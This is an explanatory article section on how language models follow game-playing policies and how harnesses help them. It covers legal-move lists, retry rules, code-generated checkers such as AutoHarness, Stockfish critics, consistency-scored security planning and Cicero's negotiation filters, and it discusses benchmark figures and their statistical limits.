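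How often a player should fold also depends on which hands the opponent raises with. GPT-5 mini raised 98.3% of its hands from the small blind, so folding less often against it is the kind of exploitation the prompt permits. Gemini 3 Pro raised only 52.8%, so its raising hands were stronger on average, and folding to them more often made sense. The 7.59% figure is an average over all these opponents.

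A fold rate also doesn't show which hands the model folded. A player who folds the best 7.59% of hands has the same fold rate as one who folds the worst 7.59%. In the table, o3 and GPT-5 mini folded almost equally often, but their results differ by about 125 big blinds per 100 hands.

A better test would start with the first hand of each 100-hand episode, when the model has no record of how its opponent plays and so has little basis for deviating from equilibrium. Each model played about 1,800 of these hands. A poker-solving program could supply the equilibrium probabilities for each hand and raise size, and the total variation distance would measure how far the model's choices were from them. The records identify the players by model name, however, so a model might still bring in expectations about its opponent. For later hands, a grader would have to check whether the earlier hands showed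 the tendency that the model claimed to be exploiting. The grader could use the explanations that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues require the models to give.

Which model is stronger also depends on the game. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in chess but eighth of ten in poker, where its cautious style lost money. Neither ranking measures how closely the models followed their instructions, so the poker losses don't show that Gemini 3 Pro departed furthest from its instructions.

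## Should the model carry out the policy, or code around it?

If the aim is to play the right moves, the model doesn't have to produce them alone. Every harness already does part of a player's work by describing the position and reading the reply, and it can do much more. The table lists the main options in order of how much of this work they take from the model.

| Option | What the code does | What the model still does |
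|---|---|---|
| List the legal moves | Adds A(s), the set of legal moves, to the prompt | Chooses a move, and may ignore the list |
| Reject illegal replies | Checks each reply against the rules and asks again if it fails | Chooses among the legal moves |
| Choose among checked candidates | Tests proposed moves and plays one that passes | Proposes the moves |
| Play the whole policy | Works out every move | Nothing during the game, though it may have written the code |

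### Listing the legal moves

A model that has a list of legal moves can copy one, so the list should nearly eliminate illegal moves. But *ChessArena* reports that models that don't reason at length often skipped the analysis when they had the list, whereas without it they compared several moves and often chose a better one. The paper supports this with a few printed examples, not a count.

In one example, each side has made three moves and Black has just captured a pawn in the centre. With the list, Qwen3-235B pushed a pawn and gave no reasons. Without it, the model compared five moves and brought out a bishop, which the researchers consider better. But its reasoning relied partly on false statements about the board. White would normally take the pawn back, and the model objected to doing so with the knight, claiming that the black queen could recapture, but a black pawn blocks the queen's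 path. It also called the material equal when White was a pawn down.

The researchers also tested models on 1,000 positions, with and without the list. They counted how often each model chose one of the top three moves according to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Each cell below gives the result with the list, then without it, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Legal moves | Top-three moves | Top-three moves as a share of legal ones |
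|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% / 71.6% | 25.9% / 29.3% | 27% / 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% / 85.5% | 37.6% / 40.5% | 38% / 47% |
| o3 | 99.6% / 98.0% | 58.7% / 62.0% | 59% / 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% / 68.4% | 26.1% / 18.2% | 26% / 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% / 82.5% | 32.7% / 23.7% | 33% / 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.8% / 64.2% | 24.9% / 17.0% | 28% / 26% |

The first three models each chose top moves about 3 percentage points more often without the list. The standard error of each gap is about 2 points, so chance may explain some of the difference. Qwen3-235B, the model in the example, did worse overall without the list. GPT-4.1 has the largest difference in the last column, but this comparison favours the test without the list, because the positions where a model finds a legal move unaided are probably easier.

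In full games, the list helped. The leaderboard has five cases where a model played in the same mode with and without the list, and its rating was higher with the list in all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was rated 1819 with the list and 1616 without it. These are 2025 models, and a current model that rarely makes illegal moves has less to gain from a list.

### Rejecting illegal replies

A harness can instead leave the list out and reject any illegal move. If it repeats the same prompt until it gets a legal move, the probability of each legal move becomes

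$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_M(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in A(s)} \pi_M(b \mid s)}.$$

In the first noughts-and-crosses position, this raises the probability of the block from 0.90 to 0.9375 and the total probability of the wrong legal moves from 0.06 to 0.0625. The block is still 15 times as probable as those moves combined.

Most harnesses also add a warning to the new prompt, which changes C(s) and therefore the model's probabilities. A message that square 7 is occupied might lead the model to reread the board and block, or it might draw the model's attention away from the top row. Either way, the final block rate must be between 90% and 94%, because only the 4% of turns with an illegal or unreadable reply reach a second prompt.

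A new game may not have a program that checks moves, so someone has to write one. *AutoHarness*, from Google DeepMind, automates this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write two functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. The system tests the code in ten copies of the game, stopping a run at the first illegal move, and gives the model up to five failures with their error messages. The model revises both functions if the checking function accepted an illegal move, but only the proposing function if the checking function correctly rejected it.

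The system keeps many versions of the code in a tree and uses Thompson sampling to choose which one to revise, which usually picks promising options but sometimes tries uncertain ones. The search stops when every move is legal or time runs out. The search took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess.

In new test runs, the finished code by itself reached a 100% legal-move rate in all 145 games. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the moves and the code checked them, the rate was below 100% in 7 of 16 one-player games. The lowest rate was 96.59%, in a sliding-tile puzzle, compared with 84.70% for the model without the code's checks. The remaining illegal moves could be due to a limit on retries or to positions that the test runs never reached.

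The harness also improved results. In two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the harness beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 games, winning 56.3% of matches to Pro's 38.2%. It beat Flash without the harness in 12 of 16 games, which is a more direct measure of the harness's effect because both sides used the same model.

### Critics that judge legal moves

A harness can also reject legal moves if it has a way to judge them. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested this on 600 chess positions with a forced checkmate in at most three moves. One program, or *critic*, rejected illegal moves. A second used Stockfish to reject legal moves that did not bring checkmate closer. The models had up to ten attempts per position, and after each rejection they received a reason and a list of legal moves to try.

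| Model | Correct with one attempt | Correct within ten separate attempts | Correct within ten attempts with critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | 1.2% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.7% | 3.8% | 12.1% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 27.9% | 58.7% | 33.8% |

With the critics, RedPajama, a small general-purpose model, also produced a valid move in 95.3% of positions, up from 19.3% with one attempt. Guessing from the list of legal moves could produce the gain in accuracy. One of Tang's printed examples has 33 legal moves and one solution. A player who wasted the first attempt and then picked nine different moves at random would find the solution 27% of the time.

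ChessGPT-Base, which had already trained on chess data, did much better with ten separate attempts than with feedback. Tang suggests that critics help less when the model has already learned some of the knowledge they provide. The feedback may also have hurt performance by making the prompt less like the chess text the model had learned from.

A more basic problem is that a critic able to enforce a whole policy can often choose the move itself, without the model. Stockfish finds the right move in these puzzles within 0.05 seconds, so the harness could have played that move without asking the model. Similarly, a critic that enforced the whole noughts-and-crosses instruction would have to identify square 3 as the block, and could then play it. A critic is more useful when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku grid, or when it enforces only part of the policy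 and leaves the rest to the model.

### Comparing the model's own candidates

Without an outside judge, a harness can check whether the model's own predictions agree. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, do this for recovery from cyberattacks, which is not a game but also requires a sequence of actions. At each step the model proposes N actions and predicts how much longer the recovery will take after each one. If those predictions are T₁ to T_N and their average is T̄, the consistency score is

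$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T_i-\bar{T})^2\right),$$

where β sets how heavily disagreement counts. If the score is above a threshold, the harness takes the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it holds back, gets feedback on that action from an expert or a simulated copy of the network, adds the feedback to the prompt and requests new candidates.

The experiments use three candidates, a β of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 5 steps score 1, so the harness acts. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 score 0.82, so it does not act. The score measures only whether the predictions agree, so three useless actions with the same optimistic forecast also score 1.

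The method guarantees a limit on how often hallucinated actions score above a threshold. Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it does not shorten the expected recovery, which is a much broader definition than making a false statement. To set the threshold, they collect 100 cases in which the harness would have chosen a hallucinated action. For a 5% limit, the threshold is the 96th-lowest score among these cases. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 5/101, or just under 5%.

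This limits the share of bad actions that the harness accepts, but bad actions may make up a larger share of the accepted ones. For example, if half of the proposed actions are bad, and the harness accepts 5% of the bad ones and 50% of the good ones, about 9% of the accepted actions are bad.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are drawn independently from the same distribution. This would be hard to ensure in a game, where each position depends on the last and an opponent can steer towards unusual ones. Even in the security setting, feedback changes the prompt, so later candidates may follow a different distribution. A second result, that the process eventually settles on the best action, requires the model to choose as an ideal Bayesian learner would and the feedback to be an unbiased numerical reward, but the experiments used text feedback.

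On 25 recorded attacks, the method recovered in 12.0 actions on average, compared with 16.2 for the best of three much larger models. It had the advantages of outside feedback and a model fine-tuned for the task. When Hammar and colleagues removed the option to hold back, the rate of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. Holding back also triggers the outside feedback, so some of that benefit may come from the feedback and not from the consistency score.

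### Letting code play the game

In its most extreme version, *AutoHarness* has Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program that plays the whole game, with no language model running during play. The search scores a program 0 if it makes an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the reward, from 0 to 1.

Across 16 one-player games, these programs had an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high thinking. They cost almost nothing to run, whereas the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. But GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in three, with eight ties. The programs' lead depends on one game, Peg Jump, in which 22% of GPT-5.2's moves were illegal. Without that game, GPT-5.2 would be ahead by 0.872 to 0.861.

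The system also needs a separate harness for each game, and the researchers excluded nine games in which players write free text, such as Mafia and Codenames. They limited their tests of code-only play to one-player games because a good two-player policy often has to search through the opponent's possible replies during the game.

The search also rewarded high scores rather than adherence to an instruction. In a bandit game, the program averaged 0.459 while GPT-5.2 averaged 1.000. A person who wanted the UCB rule could have written it in a few lines of code that followed it exactly. The noughts-and-crosses instruction would be just as easy to code, but the programmer would first have to fill its gaps.

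For two-player games, a language model can write the rules as code and leave the choice of moves to a search program. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to ten games, five of them with hidden information. The search program tried many possible continuations in the coded game and chose the move that did best. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. Such a program plays for whatever reward the code specifies, so a parent who wanted a child to win would have to change the reward, because an instruction to lose would not affect the search.

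The moves are also legal only if the coded rules are right. Lehrach and colleagues test the code against recorded games played at random and have the model correct any mismatch. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how this kind of test can miss an important rule. In a small strategy game built for the study, a tiebreak based on the remaining pieces decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A model that had not been told about the tiebreak wrote code that passed the test with a perfect score. The search program using that code won 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for one using the correct rules.

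If a rule affects a fraction r of random games, a test of N random games misses it with probability (1 − r)^N. When r is 2.5%, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time. Aguilar Martín found that the models did not work out the missing rule even from examples where it mattered. Stating the rule worked better, and so did testing the code on positions that skilled players reach. In another game, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted program was enough to expose an error.

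Moving the policy into code can therefore preserve a false assumption about the game and apply it every time. The Minesweeper program in *AutoHarness*, for instance, assumes that the board has ten mines because that is a common setup. On a board with a different number, it could miscalculate the risk of guessing. A programmer can find and correct this assumption in the code, though, unlike one inside a model.

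### Mixed policies, styles and negotiation

Code can easily follow a mixed policy once someone supplies the probabilities, because it can draw actions with a proper random number generator. Checking a model's moves one at a time can't show whether it follows the policy, since every action with a positive probability is allowed. Rejecting unreadable replies can even make the play depart from the policy. Suppose a poker model correctly decides to bet 60% of the time and check 40%, but writes an unreadable amount in a third of its bets. Readable bets and checks then each make up 40% of its replies, so if the harness repeats the prompt after every unreadable reply, the model ends up betting only half the time. A harness can avoid this by drawing the action itself and asking the model only for details such as the amount.

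An instruction such as "play aggressively" is harder, because it states no probabilities. Tang suggests "soft critics" for playing style but does not test them. A critic could count how often a poker player raises, but a model could satisfy it by raising with the wrong hands.

Another language model could judge the style instead, even if it made some mistakes. Suppose 20% of a player's moves depart from the style, and the judge catches 80% of those but wrongly rejects 10% of the good moves. If the harness asks for another move after each rejection and these probabilities stay the same, only about 5% of the accepted moves are departures. The share would be higher if one departure made another more likely on the next try, and a judge built from the same model as the player may overlook the same mistakes every time.

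*AutoHarness* describes a version with the roles reversed, in which code proposes legal moves and the model ranks them. To produce an aggressive style, the code could offer only sound moves and let the model pick the most aggressive one. This would keep the model from playing an unsound move for the sake of style, though it might still rate moves as aggressive that the instructor would not.

In negotiation, messages are actions, and code can check only some of what they contain. It can block an offer below a seller's minimum price, but it can't easily detect whether a friendly sentence hints at that minimum. Meta's 2022 system Cicero used filters for this kind of problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A planning program chose the moves, a language model wrote messages to fit them, and the filters discarded messages that contradicted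 the state of the game, did not match the planned moves or would have weakened Cicero's position. Several of these filters were trained models, so they could also make mistakes.

In Rahmati and Zhao's detective game, the program that controlled the clues likewise reduced critical hallucinations but did not eliminate them, because the model still wrote the suspect's lines.
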